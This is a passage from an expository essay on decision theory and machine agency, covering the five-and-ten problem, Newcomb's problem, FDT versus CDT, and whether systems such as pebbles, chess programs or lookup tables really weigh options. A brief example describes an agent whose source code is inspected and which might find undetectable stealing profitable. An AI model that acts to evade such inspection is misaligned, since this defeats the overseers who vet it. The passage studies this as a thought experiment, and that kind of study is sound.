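The spurious proof relies on the agent being able to prove that it won't take the ten. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes blocking this by making the agent defy any proof of its own action. If it finds a proof that it will take the five, it takes the ten. Such a proof would have a false conclusion, so an agent whose axioms are true never finds one. It can no longer prove "if I take the ten, I get nothing" just by proving that it won't take the ten, and has to work out the payoff from how the universe operates. An agent that instead does whatever it proves it will do is easy to manipulate. *5 dollars is better than 10 dollars* gives the example of an agent that kills itself if it can prove that it will, and otherwise drinks coffee. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove that it will kill itself, so it does.

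Under what researchers call the chicken rule, an agent takes any action it proves it will not take. The drawback is that the agent can never prove what it is going to do, however simple the problem and however long it thinks. The rule also makes errors dangerous. If a mistake in a robot's axioms let it prove that it would not drive down the stairs, it would drive down them.

For agents that learn from experience, the counterpart of the chicken rule is to take each action at random now and then. This is called epsilon-exploration, after the Greek letter for a small probability. If the agent takes the ten at random in one round out of a hundred, then after a thousand rounds it has seen the ten pay out about ten times. The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat those rounds as a separate case and learn nothing about the ordinary ones. It also needs many similar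 rounds, and has to take bad actions in some of them.

Exploration can even mislead an agent, because it shows what happens when the agent takes an action unpredictably. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read its source code and wants a guard who would never steal. The interviewer might not foresee an unpredictable theft, or might excuse it as a fluke, so stealing looks profitable to the agent. But if the agent concluded that it should routinely steal, the interviewer would see this in the code and not hire it.

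No real machine can be completely certain of its own action, because hardware occasionally fails. Every action therefore has some small probability, which removes the division by zero, but the resulting estimate of an action's value may not be sensible. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives the example of an agent that can take $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes it do the opposite of what it would otherwise have done, and it then has to pay $1,000 for a medical check-up. Suppose the agent almost always takes the $1, and takes the $100 only when a cosmic ray hits it. It should then expect taking the $100 to leave it with 100 − 1,000 = −$900, so it takes the $1. Its probabilities are accurate, but only because it almost always takes the $1.

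An agent can also be uncertain about mathematics. It can assign a probability to "this code returns 10" before the code has run, just as a mathematician might give odds on an unproved conjecture. A logical inductor produces such probabilities by running a market in which simple programs, called traders, bet on mathematical statements. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* explains that the same problem arises here. If a trader's bets convince the agent that the ten is worthless, the agent takes the five, and a bet on what happens if it takes the ten is never settled. The trader therefore loses no money and can do the same in the next round. The post considers exploration as a fix, but exploration has the drawbacks described above.

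Another option is to weaken the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) argues that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they allow self-referential sentences, because they contain the principles behind Löb's theorem. The paper proposes two logics that avoid this. However, to stay consistent, a logic with self-referential sentences must drop at least one of these principles, all of which seem plausible. For knowledge, one of them is that if an agent knows something, it knows that it knows it.

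These repairs are all meant to keep bad conditionals out of the agent's reasoning, but they don't settle which conditionals it should use. Decision theorists disagree about that even for agents that never prove anything about themselves.

### Newcomb's problem and three kinds of "would"

According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the main decision theories differ only in how they construct hypotheticals, which are pictures of how the world might look if the agent took a given action. This difference matters in Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

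An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only box B. Earlier, a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time predicted what the agent would do. She put the million in box B if she expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. The contents can no longer change.

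Evidential decision theory (EDT) scores an action by what one should expect on learning that one has taken it. If the agent takes only box B, the predictor probably foresaw this, so the box has a 0.99 chance of being full. If the agent takes both, the chance is 0.01. The expected values are

- one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

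so EDT recommends taking one box.

Causal decision theory (CDT) scores an action by what it would cause. Nothing the agent does now can affect box B, so its probability of being full, p, must be the same in both hypotheticals:

- one box: p × $1,000,000
- both boxes: p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking only box B for every value of p. If box B is full, taking both yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000, and if it is empty, taking both yields $1,000 instead of nothing. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, a blog post, traces this argument to a general principle: you should not choose an act if you know that some identifiable alternative would leave you better off.

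Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares defend, scores the possible outputs of the agent's decision procedure. The predictor made her prediction by working out what that procedure would do, so her model and the agent are like two calculators working on the same sum. If the procedure's output were "one box", she would very probably have predicted one box. FDT therefore gives the same expected values as EDT, $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, and also recommends one box.

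EDT and FDT recommend different actions when an action is evidence of something that doesn't depend on the agent's decision procedure. In a case that Yudkowsky and Soares take from Soares and Fallenstein, there is a rumour that the agent's house has termites, which would cost the agent $1,000,000. A predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true. She sends the agent a letter asking for $1,000 only if either the house has no termites and the agent will pay, or it has termites and the agent will refuse. Once the letter has arrived, paying is excellent evidence that there are no termites, so EDT recommends paying. CDT and FDT both recommend refusing, because neither paying nor having a decision procedure that pays gets rid of termites.

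Defenders of two-boxing say that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor rewards an action that anyone could take, whatever procedure led to it. We don't need to settle this decades-old argument to describe how a machine works. The same agent, with the same beliefs about the predictor and the same desire for money, takes one box or two depending on how its program computes what would happen if it took each action.

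### Which variable to set

The computer scientist Judea Pearl worked out a precise method for computing the effects of an action. It starts from a graph in which arrows run from causes to effects. To find out what would happen if a variable had a certain value, we set it to that value, cut the arrows leading into it, and recalculate everything downstream. Pearl writes this operation as "do".

Suppose a house's heating comes on when it is cold outside. If we see that the heating is on, we can infer that it is probably cold out, but not if we switched it on ourselves, because the setting then no longer depends on the weather. Pearl's method represents this by cutting the arrow from the weather to the heating in a causal diagram. The indoor temperature still depends on the heating, so it goes up.

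With this notation, the three theories fit on three lines, where E stands for the expected value and V for the utility of the outcome:

- EDT: E(V given Action = a)
- CDT: E(V given do(Action = a))
- FDT: E(V given do(Output = a))

"Action" is what the agent physically does, and "Output" is the result of its decision procedure for the inputs it has. CDT sets Action and FDT sets Output, both using the same operation. The rules for that operation don't specify which variable an agent should set.

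To evaluate an action, a program could suppose a change to at least three things: the action itself, the state of its own circuits, or the output of its decision procedure. In Newcomb's problem, changing only the action leaves the prediction as it was, so the agent takes both boxes. If the predictor scanned the agent's circuits, a different circuit state would have caused a different prediction, so an agent that supposes a change to its circuits takes one box. An agent that supposes a change to the procedure's output also takes one box, but this third method can give a different answer from the second when nobody has scanned the agent. Suppose two robots in separate rooms run the same program, nobody has scanned either, and each can cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get $1,000,000 each, and if both defect, they get $1,000 each. If only one defects, it gets $1,001,000 and the other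 gets nothing. Changing one robot's action or circuits doesn't affect the other robot, so under the first two methods it should defect. Changing the output of the shared program changes what both robots do, so under the third method a robot should cooperate, because it gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect.

Interventions also solve the simple five-and-ten problem. The agent sets its action to "take the ten" and cuts the arrow from its source code to its action. The universe pays out whatever the agent takes, so the result is $10, even though the code leads to the five. Yudkowsky and Soares think CDT is wrong to separate the action from the code in this way. They compare it to imagining that a working calculator displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048, while the sum remains 7336. Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, rejects this description. He thinks that when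 a causal decision theorist considers what would happen if you took one box, they are considering a scenario in which your decision function outputs one box. Pearl's method is only one way to formulate CDT, and Schwarz thinks that even Pearl's version need not appeal to anything impossible.

FDT's graph is also hard to construct. Pearl explained how to discover causal arrows through observation and experiment, but nobody has a comparable method for finding what depends on the output of a mathematical function. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the agent already has a correct graph, and call discovering these dependencies perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

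### Supposing something impossible

Mathematics determines the output of a decision procedure once its inputs are fixed, so a different output is as impossible as a different sum for 6288 + 1048. Philosophers call a conditional that starts from an impossible supposition a counterpossible. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that there is no satisfactory account of how to reason with counterpossibles, and that this is FDT's main drawback compared with CDT. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) had asked which laws of logic fail under such a supposition, and were not sure that the question has a meaningful answer.

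Schwarz, who reviewed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal, points out that mathematicians do suppose impossible things. To prove that there is no largest prime, they suppose that there is one and derive a contradiction. But anything follows from a contradiction. Suppose FDT's suppositions worked this way, and the procedure in fact outputs "one box". Then if it had output "both boxes", box B would have been empty, but it would also have contained a million dollars, and even a round square. The same thing happened in the five-and-ten problem, where a false "if" made the conditional true whatever came after "then".

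Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people manage to reason about such matters anyway. Mathematicians discuss what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its denial is probably a contradiction. And an FDT agent only has to answer a narrow range of questions, such as how a prediction would change if the agent's output were different. This reply is encouraging but incomplete, because those mathematicians don't know whether the conjecture is true, while an agent that has worked out its own output has the harder task of reasoning from a supposition it knows to be false.

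Kocurek offers a fuller defence in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, although he favours CDT. He notes that philosophers have developed several accounts on which a counterpossible can be false. Some add impossible worlds to the possible ones and rank them by similarity to ours. Others extend causal graphs to include mathematical facts. Kocurek's own approach treats a counterpossible as a temporary change in what the words mean, made to explore what would be true under the new interpretation.

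This approach also helps Kocurek answer another of Schwarz's worries, that an agent reasoning from an impossible supposition may no longer have coherent probabilities. The agent presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic, which entails that the supposition is false. But in ordinary probability theory, one can't be certain of some premises and also certain of something they rule out. Kocurek distinguishes the agent's use of words such as "not" and "and" from the theorist's. The laws of probability hold for the words as the theorist uses them, even when the agent is reasoning in an unusual way, so the agent can still calculate expected utilities.

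It is harder to say what the agent should hold fixed. Suppose its procedure has one output in Newcomb's problem and another in an unrelated problem. If the agent supposes a different output in Newcomb's problem, should the other output stay the same? If it should change too, Schwarz argues, FDT could recommend an act in one problem because of the advantages of a different act in the other. Kocurek accepts that only some reinterpretations are reasonable and that context determines which, so the question remains open. He suggests that artificial agents might learn from experience which dependencies are most useful to assume.

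FDT may be able to avoid impossible suppositions. Schwarz asks why the agent doesn't simply suppose that it is the kind of agent who takes one box, since such an agent could exist. Kocurek makes a similar proposal by distinguishing two readings of "if my decision algorithm had recommended one box". "My decision algorithm" can mean the particular function the agent actually runs, which could not have had a different output, or whichever algorithm the agent has, which could have been a different one. He argues that the second reading still gives FDT's verdict in Newcomb's problem, and that it suits people, who rarely know what algorithm they follow. But a program that can read its source code and holds fixed which function it runs must still suppose something impossible when it considers a different output. The proposal also seems less suited to the two robots in separate rooms, because if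 one robot had run a different program, that would not have changed the program in the other.

Schwarz's remaining objections concern FDT's advice. Suppose a blackmailer will ruin you unless you pay $1, just once. FDT recommends refusing, because blackmailers who can predict your response would probably have left you alone if you were the kind of person who refuses. Schwarz replies that you are already being blackmailed, so you can no longer avoid it. Agents that follow FDT face less blackmail on average, but they do worse once it happens. He admits that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

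In another of Schwarz's examples, you are deciding whether to have a child. You know a child would make you miserable, but you would rather live miserably than never have existed. Your father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had recommended against having children, you probably wouldn't exist, so FDT recommends having the child. A commenter on Schwarz's post objected that the story leads to an infinite regress of fathers and is inconsistent if every prediction is perfect. Schwarz replied that he had imperfect correlations in mind. The story is consistent if the correlations are imperfect, and agents that follow CDT have better lives in it.

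### What the choice criterion leaves out

The agent in the five-and-ten problem doesn't evaluate taking the ten, though it appears to meet the choice criterion. It assigns a number to each of two options and takes the five because the five has the higher number. But once it is settled that the agent takes the five, "if I take the ten, I get 0" is true only because the agent doesn't take the ten, and "if I take the ten, I get 5" and "if I take the ten, I get 10" are true for the same reason. The conditional rules out no outcome, so the 0 isn't a prediction, even an inaccurate one. To evaluate an option, a system needs a way of supposing that it takes the option so that some outcomes follow and others don't.

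EDT, CDT and FDT all aim to provide a way to evaluate an action the program will not take, though EDT can't when the program is certain it won't take that action, and FDT can only if counterpossibles make sense. Programs that follow different theories can all meet the criterion. But "evaluates actions by their expected effects" doesn't fully describe any of them, because it leaves open what the program holds fixed when it supposes a different action. In Newcomb's problem, whether the program takes one box or two depends on what it holds fixed.

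For most of the machines considered so far, the detail makes no difference. Yudkowsky and Soares note that the three theories agree whenever an agent's action is correlated only with its effects. Turning on the heating warms the room, and moving a bishop changes the board, but neither is a sign of what a predictor did yesterday. In these programs, the programmer has also decided what to hold fixed, by writing a `predict` function that takes the option as an argument. That function separates the agent from the rest of the world, a step that Demski and Garrabrant consider most of the work. A system that builds its own world model, containing copies or predictors of itself, would have to make that separation on its own.

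## Is it a fact or an interpretation that a system weighs options?

The calculating robot was easy to judge because its program had labels such as `options`, `predict` and `score`. A physical robot has only voltages in circuits, and somebody has to work out which of them represent the two doors and the scores of 5 and 4. When Salamon proposed her definition, some readers objected that with enough ingenuity one can find options and scores in anything, even a pebble. If they are right, everything meets the choice criterion, so it can't distinguish a chess program from a river.

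### The pebble objection

In principle, one could work out the laws of physics by studying a pebble closely enough. These laws determine what the pebble would do in any circumstances, so they supply plenty of counterfactuals. We can then assign a utility of 1 to the motion that the laws prescribe and 0 to every other motion. On this description, the pebble "could" fly upwards, "prefers" to fall, and falls. A planet likewise "could" go elsewhere if the other bodies had different masses, and stays in its orbit because that option ranks highest. We can't rule out the planet on the grounds that physics fixes its path in advance, because physics also fixes the path of the robot, and we said that the robot chooses anyway.

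Physicists can find a planet's path by looking for the one along which a quantity called the action is stationary, which often means smallest. The action can look like the planet's utility function, but physicists can write the same orbit as the maximum or minimum of many other functions, and nothing about the planet makes one of these functions its preference. The orbit is equally consistent with the planet having a preference that it can't act on.

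Defenders of Salamon's definition replied that the options have to be physically present in the system, not just in the mind of the person describing it. In a chess computer, an engineer can point to the memory cells that hold a candidate move and its score. Nobody has found anything similar in a pebble. The upward flight and its utility of 0 exist only in the objector's description. The objector can infer the counterfactuals from the pebble, but this doesn't show that they are in the pebble. One could infer the same laws from a spoon, so the inference doesn't explain how a pebble in particular comes to fall.

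Another reply is that describing a system as weighing options helps us predict some systems but not others. The pebble's position and the forces on it are enough to predict its fall. A description in terms of options requires all of that information, plus a list of utilities that somebody worked out from it, and predicts nothing more. The chess program is easier to predict when described this way. Someone who knows that it looks a few moves ahead and takes the best line can often guess its move without tracing its transistors.

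These replies suggest two tests. One could search a system for states that represent options and their scores, or check whether treating it as an agent helps predict its behavior. Philosophers have developed both ideas at length, and the tests can give different results.

### When does a physical object run a program?

The search for the right internal states is part of an older problem about what it takes for a physical object to run a given program. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton (an abstract machine that moves between a limited number of states by fixed rules).

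His method works for our robot. Suppose its deliberation has four stages: it stores 5 for the left door, stores 4 for the right door, marks "go left" as best, and signals the motors. A pebble warming in the sun for four seconds is never in exactly the same physical state twice, so we can use the label "stores 5 for the left door" for whatever state it is in during the first second, and label the other three seconds in the same way. Under these labels, the pebble goes through all four stages in the right order. Similarly, John Searle wrote that the wall behind him was implementing the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of molecular movements in the wall has the same structure as the program.

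David Chalmers replied in the 1990s that a mapping of this kind covers only what actually happened. A program also specifies what would happen from other states and with other inputs. If the robot's stored probability for the latch had been 0.3, it would have stored 3 for the left door and turned right. For the pebble to run the same program, it would need a state that stands for 0.3 and leads to the state for "go right". We labeled no such states. We could invent some, but nothing about the pebble would make them follow one another as the program requires.

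Chalmers noticed that this requirement is still too weak for programs that take no input. An object with a reliable clock and a dial with many settings would meet it. We can let each setting stand for a different starting state of the program, and each later clock reading stand for the state the program would have reached by then. This mapping covers runs that never happen, although the object only keeps time. Chalmers therefore also required the separate parts of a program's state to correspond to separate parts of the object. The robot stores the latch's reliability in one place and the value of each room in another, and each number affects the scores in its own way. On the dial, a single setting stands for all the numbers, so nobody could change the value of room A separately from the latch's reliability, just as nobody could in the robot with the typed-in totals.

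Searle conceded that a stricter definition might exclude his wall, but he still held that computation exists only relative to an observer, because physical properties alone don't make anything a symbol. Chalmers agreed that any object runs many programs and that we choose which of them interest us. But he argued that once we specify a program exactly, whether an object runs it is a fact about the object's causes and effects.

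The choice criterion also requires the robot's numbers to be connected to the latch, the rooms and the motors, since otherwise they could just as well represent something unrelated. Those connections are also physical facts, though philosophers disagree about which connections give a state its meaning.

### Predictable as an agent

Dennett, who explained Drescher's choice machines to Reason magazine, takes the other approach. He distinguishes several strategies for predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, we predict its behaviour from what it is made of and the laws of physics. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. For Dennett, a system really has beliefs and desires if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour reliably and in detail.

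In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) discuss three of Dennett's examples. If we treat a falling stone as wanting to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it follows a parabola, so it is easier to use Newton's laws. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it's too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the set point" are about equally simple descriptions. For a computer that plays a game well, it is far easier to assume that it is trying to win than to describe its circuits.

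Orseau and colleagues turn this comparison into a calculation. A device, in their terms, is a system that we describe directly by a rule from inputs to outputs. An agent is a system that we describe by a goal, together with how reliably it acts to achieve that goal. If an observer considers the two descriptions equally likely at the start, Bayes's rule gives

P(agent given behaviour) = P(behaviour given agent) / (P(behaviour given agent) + P(behaviour given device))

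Suppose the rooms behind our two doors sometimes swap places, and we watch six trips. Room A is behind the left door on three trips and the right door on the other three, and the robot enters room A every time. Our agent model is "heads for room A, and takes the correct door with probability 0.9 on each trip". Our device model is "turns left with probability 0.9 on each trip".

- agent: 0.9^6 ≈ 0.531
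- device: 0.9^3 × 0.1^3 ≈ 0.00073

The robot's behaviour was 729 times as likely under the agent model as under the device model. An observer who began by thinking agents and devices equally common would therefore give a probability of 729/730, or about 0.999, that the robot is an agent. One who began by thinking devices a thousand times more common would give a probability of 729/1,729, or about 0.42.

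The result also depends on which devices we consider. Suppose a red sign always hangs over the door to room A. The device "turns towards the red sign with a probability of 0.9" also gives the six trips a probability of 0.531. The observer then has no reason to change their initial view, however many trips they watch.

Orseau and colleagues tried their method on a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. They model the triangle either as a device, which responds only to its last move and to what is in the cell in front of it, or as an agent, which aims for one of the balloons and occasionally makes mistakes. For each kind of model, they report minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the triangle's path, so a lower number means a better prediction.

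| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | over 100 million to 1 for device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 940 to 1 for agent |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 were enough | 83.53 | 72.04 | 98,000 to 1 for agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 12 to 1 for device |

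The clumsy trip to the blue balloon counts as stronger evidence of agency than the perfect trip to the magenta one, because the blue balloon is hard to reach and a device that reacts only to the next cell would be unlikely to get there.

In another run, the triangle set off for one balloon and then turned back for another. When the agent models allowed only one goal, the odds favored the device description by about a trillion to one. Orseau and colleagues then allowed the goal to change along the way, and the odds favored the agent description by hundreds of trillions to one. The two calculations used the same path and differed only in the observer's idea of an agent.

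Including every possible device does not avoid this problem. Orseau and colleagues consider the set of all computable devices, with more weight on those that have shorter programs. One of these devices contains a general planner that can pursue any goal it receives, so an agent description can be shorter than the best device description by at most the length of that planner, however long we watch. They discuss penalising devices that take a long time to compute, but this may make everything look like an agent, because the planning in agent descriptions is not penalised. To compensate, they suggest a heavier penalty on complicated goals. Both penalties are reasonable, but the observer has to choose them.

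Even a very confident verdict doesn't establish whether the system meets the choice criterion. The simulator let the experimenter dictate the triangle's moves, so a triangle that heads straight for a balloon may contain no planning. Similarly, a metal ball that rolls through a maze may look purposeful because someone is moving a magnet under the table. Orseau and colleagues give the less artificial example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Its policy network can play at a high level by reacting to the board position, without the program's usual search through possible continuations. They think such a system strongly invites the intentional stance, although they call it entirely reactive.

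### Every policy maximises something

Better statistics can't make behaviour reveal a system's goal, because every policy maximises some utility function. Take any policy, and let a history be a complete record of what the system sensed and did. Then define

U(history) = 1 if every action in the history is the one the policy gives, and 0 otherwise

Suppose a utility function assigns 1 to whatever a deterministic policy does and 0 to everything else. A system that follows the policy always gets 1, the highest possible utility, so it maximises expected utility. For the robot with its motors wired to the left, the function assigns 1 to turning left and 0 to everything else. The utility function for the pebble was built in the same way. An even simpler function assigns 0 to every history, and every policy maximises it, including tossing a coin.

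McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) prove a more general version in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, covering beliefs as well as goals. They imagine a theorist who knows exactly how a system would respond to any series of inputs. The theorist describes an environment that the system "believes" it is in, and an event that counts as success there. The description is permissible if the system's policy gives the highest possible chance of succeeding at least once in that environment. The environment needn't resemble the real one.

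Every system has at least one permissible description, though it may be trivial. If a system is deterministic, there is also a description on which its policy is better than every other, because the system believes that doing anything else would end all chance of success. No such description exists for a system that behaves randomly. A coin-tossing robot's chance of success is an average of its chances from going left and from going right, so tossing the coin can be best only if it ties with always going left and always going right.

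Requiring the beliefs to change sensibly over time doesn't remove the trivial descriptions. McGregor and colleagues show that if a description is permissible now, an updated version of it will be permissible after the next observation. The updated version can attribute beliefs that don't match the probabilities. Suppose a robot needs to succeed only once. Its first move has a 0.9 chance of succeeding and taking it to room X, and a 0.1 chance of failing and taking it to room Y. It can't tell the rooms apart. Its second move succeeds if it presses button A in room X or button B in room Y. The robot should press B, because its choice matters only if its first move failed. An observer who infers the robot's beliefs from its behaviour will conclude that it is sure it is in room Y, although the probability of that is only 0.1.

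McGregor and colleagues call their result about deterministic systems a kind of "no-go theorem", since being the best policy for some goal is not a special feature that an observer could look for. They cite Orseau and colleagues' method as one that has to overcome this problem. They also admit that their framework can't rank the permissible descriptions, though they doubt that it will ever be useful to explain an agent by saying that it believes any deviation is fatal. Attributing a belief in their sense is only a claim about behaviour, and doesn't imply that the system reasons from the belief or represents it in any particular form. Someone can be sure that a jar holds seven biscuits and have no opinion on whether the number of biscuits squared is 49, but the framework doesn't distinguish these beliefs.

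A utility function that rewards a policy for doing whatever it does is useless for prediction, because we have to know the policy before we can write the function. If we assign utilities only to rooms, not actions, the claim that a system maximizes utility could be false. Suppose a robot always goes left, whichever side room A is on. If it knows where the rooms are and both doors always open, it can't strictly prefer either room. But it could strictly prefer room A if it mistakenly believed that room A was always on the left. So we can't infer a system's goals from its behaviour without knowing its beliefs, or infer its beliefs without knowing its goals. The representation theorems avoid this problem only because they start from a much richer set of preferences.

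Looking inside the system limits how it can be interpreted. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, start from a machine's internal states and a decision problem in which the agent can't see the full state of the world. They then check whether the internal states behave like beliefs about the hidden facts, and whether the machine acts optimally given those beliefs and the goal. However, McGregor and colleagues report that earlier work on reading internal states as beliefs found the formal conditions fairly easy to meet, and found that a machine that meets them can be interpreted in more than one way. The checks also don't require the machine to compare its actions. A machine would pass if its internal state tracked the latch perfectly and its fixed rules happened to give the best action for each state.

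### Relative to what?

Some researchers conclude that there is no fact about whether a system is an agent until somebody chooses how to describe it. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) start from a common definition: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue it. They argue that each condition depends on a reference frame, meaning a set of prior commitments that they regard as arbitrary.

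We can draw the boundary between an agent and its surroundings in different places. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which we may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. In a learning program that uses a neural network, the agent might include the whole network and its random number generator, or only the last few layers. It is also hard to say which systems have goals, because we can describe a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees as having that goal, and a rock as having the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Whether a system adapts depends on what we count as adaptation. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if the rule itself must change.

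Abel and colleagues identify the source of an action using a causal definition of agents by Kenton and colleagues, which *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) also adopts. Roughly, agents are systems that would change their policy if they were aware that their decisions affected the world differently. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on which variables the causal model includes. A model of our robot with one variable for the latch and another for the robot's movement can show that the robot would go right if the latch got worse, but a model that leaves out the latch can't.

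Hallgren's *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance* (2026) goes further and treats talk of agency as a way to describe a system's behaviour compactly for a particular purpose. One example is a slime mould, a single-celled organism that spreads through a maze, withdraws from dead ends and settles on the shortest path to food. A control theorist models it as a network of tubes, in which the amount of living material in each tube moves towards a set point and towards the amounts in neighbouring tubes. A developmental biologist sees many small units that pursue goals and coordinate with one another. A computer scientist sees a distributed search algorithm, and a cognitive scientist sees no agent at all. Hallgren thinks none of these accounts is simply wrong, because each works for some predictions.

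The slime mould seems a better example for realists, who hold that a system either weighs options or doesn't. By Hallgren's own account, the control theorist expects no learning from one trial to the next, while the biologist expects flexible responses to new disturbances, so experiments can show who is right. If the control theorist's equation were the whole mechanism, the slime mould would find the shortest path without weighing any options, because nothing in the equation represents what would happen if the organism withdrew from a different branch.

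Abel and colleagues are right that we have to draw a boundary and pick variables before asking whether a system chooses. They present their case as a philosophical argument and leave a precise definition of frames and a formal proof for later work. But even if every answer requires a frame, the answers may not be arbitrary. A passenger's speed is 0 relative to the train and 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track, and both are facts. Similarly, if we draw the boundary around the robot's motors, the system inside it doesn't choose, and if we draw it around the whole robot, the system inside it does. Both answers are true because they are about different systems. Dennett himself held that the patterns visible from the intentional stance are objectively there. In his view, aliens who could predict every human movement from physics alone would still miss something real if they never noticed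 that people have beliefs and desires.

A realist can also state the choice criterion without picking a frame in advance. A system chooses if it can be divided into parts in at least one way such that some parts carry options, predicted outcomes and scores, those parts would respond to changes as the program requires, and the scores control the action. The calculating robot meets this condition even though nobody would find an option by looking at one transistor at a time. The pebble doesn't, because Chalmers's requirements exclude labels that someone attaches afterwards. It is therefore much easier to show that a system chooses, which takes only one suitable division, than to rule out every division and show that it doesn't. We can be confident that a pebble doesn't choose, but an engineer who finds no options in a network of billions of connections may have divided it up in the wrong way.

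## Does a stored table of right answers choose?

Suppose a programmer takes a chess program that searches through possible continuations and runs it on every position with only a few pieces left on the board. She records each position and the move the program selected in a table. A second program looks up the current position in this table and plays the recorded move. In these endings the two programs play the same moves, so an opponent could tell them apart only by how quickly they reply.

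By the choice criterion, only the searching program chooses. The table program looks up a single move without predicting or scoring anything. It is a situation-action machine with a very long list of rules. But we can't dismiss it as we dismissed the pebble, because it would also respond correctly to positions that happen not to come up. So it is a fair test of whether the criterion correctly separates programs that choose from those that don't.

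### Choices made elsewhere

One defence of the criterion is that the searching program already weighed these moves when the programmer ran it, and the table holds the results. Similarly, a general might compare several roads and write down the best one for each kind of weather. A driver who follows the instructions for rain and takes the northern road is carrying out the general's choice.

A system can choose at one time and only look up its stored choice at another. If the two-door robot calculates 5 and 4 on Monday, stores "go left" and only reads that entry for the rest of the week, it chose on Monday. People do this too when they decide once to take the bus whenever it rains.

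Some tables, though, contain excellent answers that nobody chose, such as the reflexes that animals evolved. Many of these reflexes work well because animals with better ones left more offspring, not because anyone predicted what each reflex would do.

The contrary view is that an agent is only a compressed table. What any deterministic agent does next, including the searching chess program, is a function of what it has observed so far, and one could in principle write that function out as a table. Searching would then save memory by working out each entry when it is needed. It would be odd if saving memory turned something that doesn't choose into something that does.

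This is right about the function, but the criterion concerns how a system produces its output. A printed multiplication table and a calculator both give 56 for 7 × 8, but only the calculator multiplies. The two chess programs also differ in more than memory. If the rules changed so that a stalemated player lost, the programmer could correct the searching program by changing one line. To correct the table-based program, she would have to build a new table, just as somebody had to redo the robot's typed-in totals.

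### Block's conversation machine

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block used a lookup table to attack the idea that intelligence is just the capacity to respond sensibly in conversation. He imagined programmers writing down every sensible typed conversation that would fit into, say, an hour. When a judge types a line, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with that line, picks one at random, and types its second line. After the judge answers, it looks for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on. The machine converses as well as a person, but Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster and that any intelligence it showed belonged to the programmers.

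Unlike the chess table, Block's machine has several possible replies when it picks one. It still doesn't meet our criterion for choosing, because it doesn't predict how the judge would react to each reply or prefer one reaction to another. This is true whether or not the machine is intelligent. Someone who thinks intelligence just means being able to hold a good conversation for an hour can still agree that no step in the machine compares the effects of its replies.

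Nobody could build the machine, because its table would be too large. If the judge had just 1,000 sensible things to type at each turn, there would be 10^30 possible sequences after ten turns. Block accepted this, since he was attacking a definition and needed only a machine that was possible in principle. But the size of the table matters a great deal if the question is whether real systems choose. The forum post *What environment properties select agents for world modeling* also describes an infinite table that impersonates an agent perfectly, and sets it aside because real systems have limited memory.

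### From compactness to effects

Suppose a situation has 40 independent yes-or-no features, such as whether it is raining and whether the bus is late. A table of the best action in each situation needs 2^40 entries, or about 1.1 trillion. With only two possible actions, each entry takes one bit, so the whole table takes about 137 gigabytes and would fit on an ordinary drive. Filling it in is harder, because a learner that met a new situation every second would need almost 35,000 years to meet them all. Each additional feature doubles the table, so 100 features would require about 1.3 × 10^30 entries, too many to store or learn.

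A system that acts well in so many situations must therefore exploit regularities, treating situations alike when their differences don't matter. Adlam and colleagues go further and argue that a function that reliably picks the best action in a complex environment must encode how the value of each action depends on the situation, for instance that rain makes walking worse and delays make the bus worse. In their view, the function must already contain a structure that predicts the outcome of each action. They also point out that a table can only interpolate when given an unfamiliar situation or a new kind of goal, though they grant that the difference between interpolating and modelling is one of degree.

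The argument establishes that the system must be compact, but a compact rule can encode the best action without encoding effects. Write Q(I, a) for the value of action a in situation I. The best action is the one with the highest Q, and it stays the same if we add any amount h(I) to the value of every action in that situation:

best action in I = the a that maximises Q(I, a) = the a that maximises Q(I, a) + h(I)

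Walking might be worth 5 and the bus 4, or walking might be worth −20 and the bus −21. The rule "walk" is right in both cases, so you can't tell from the rule which one holds. A rule also doesn't need to contain a number for each action.

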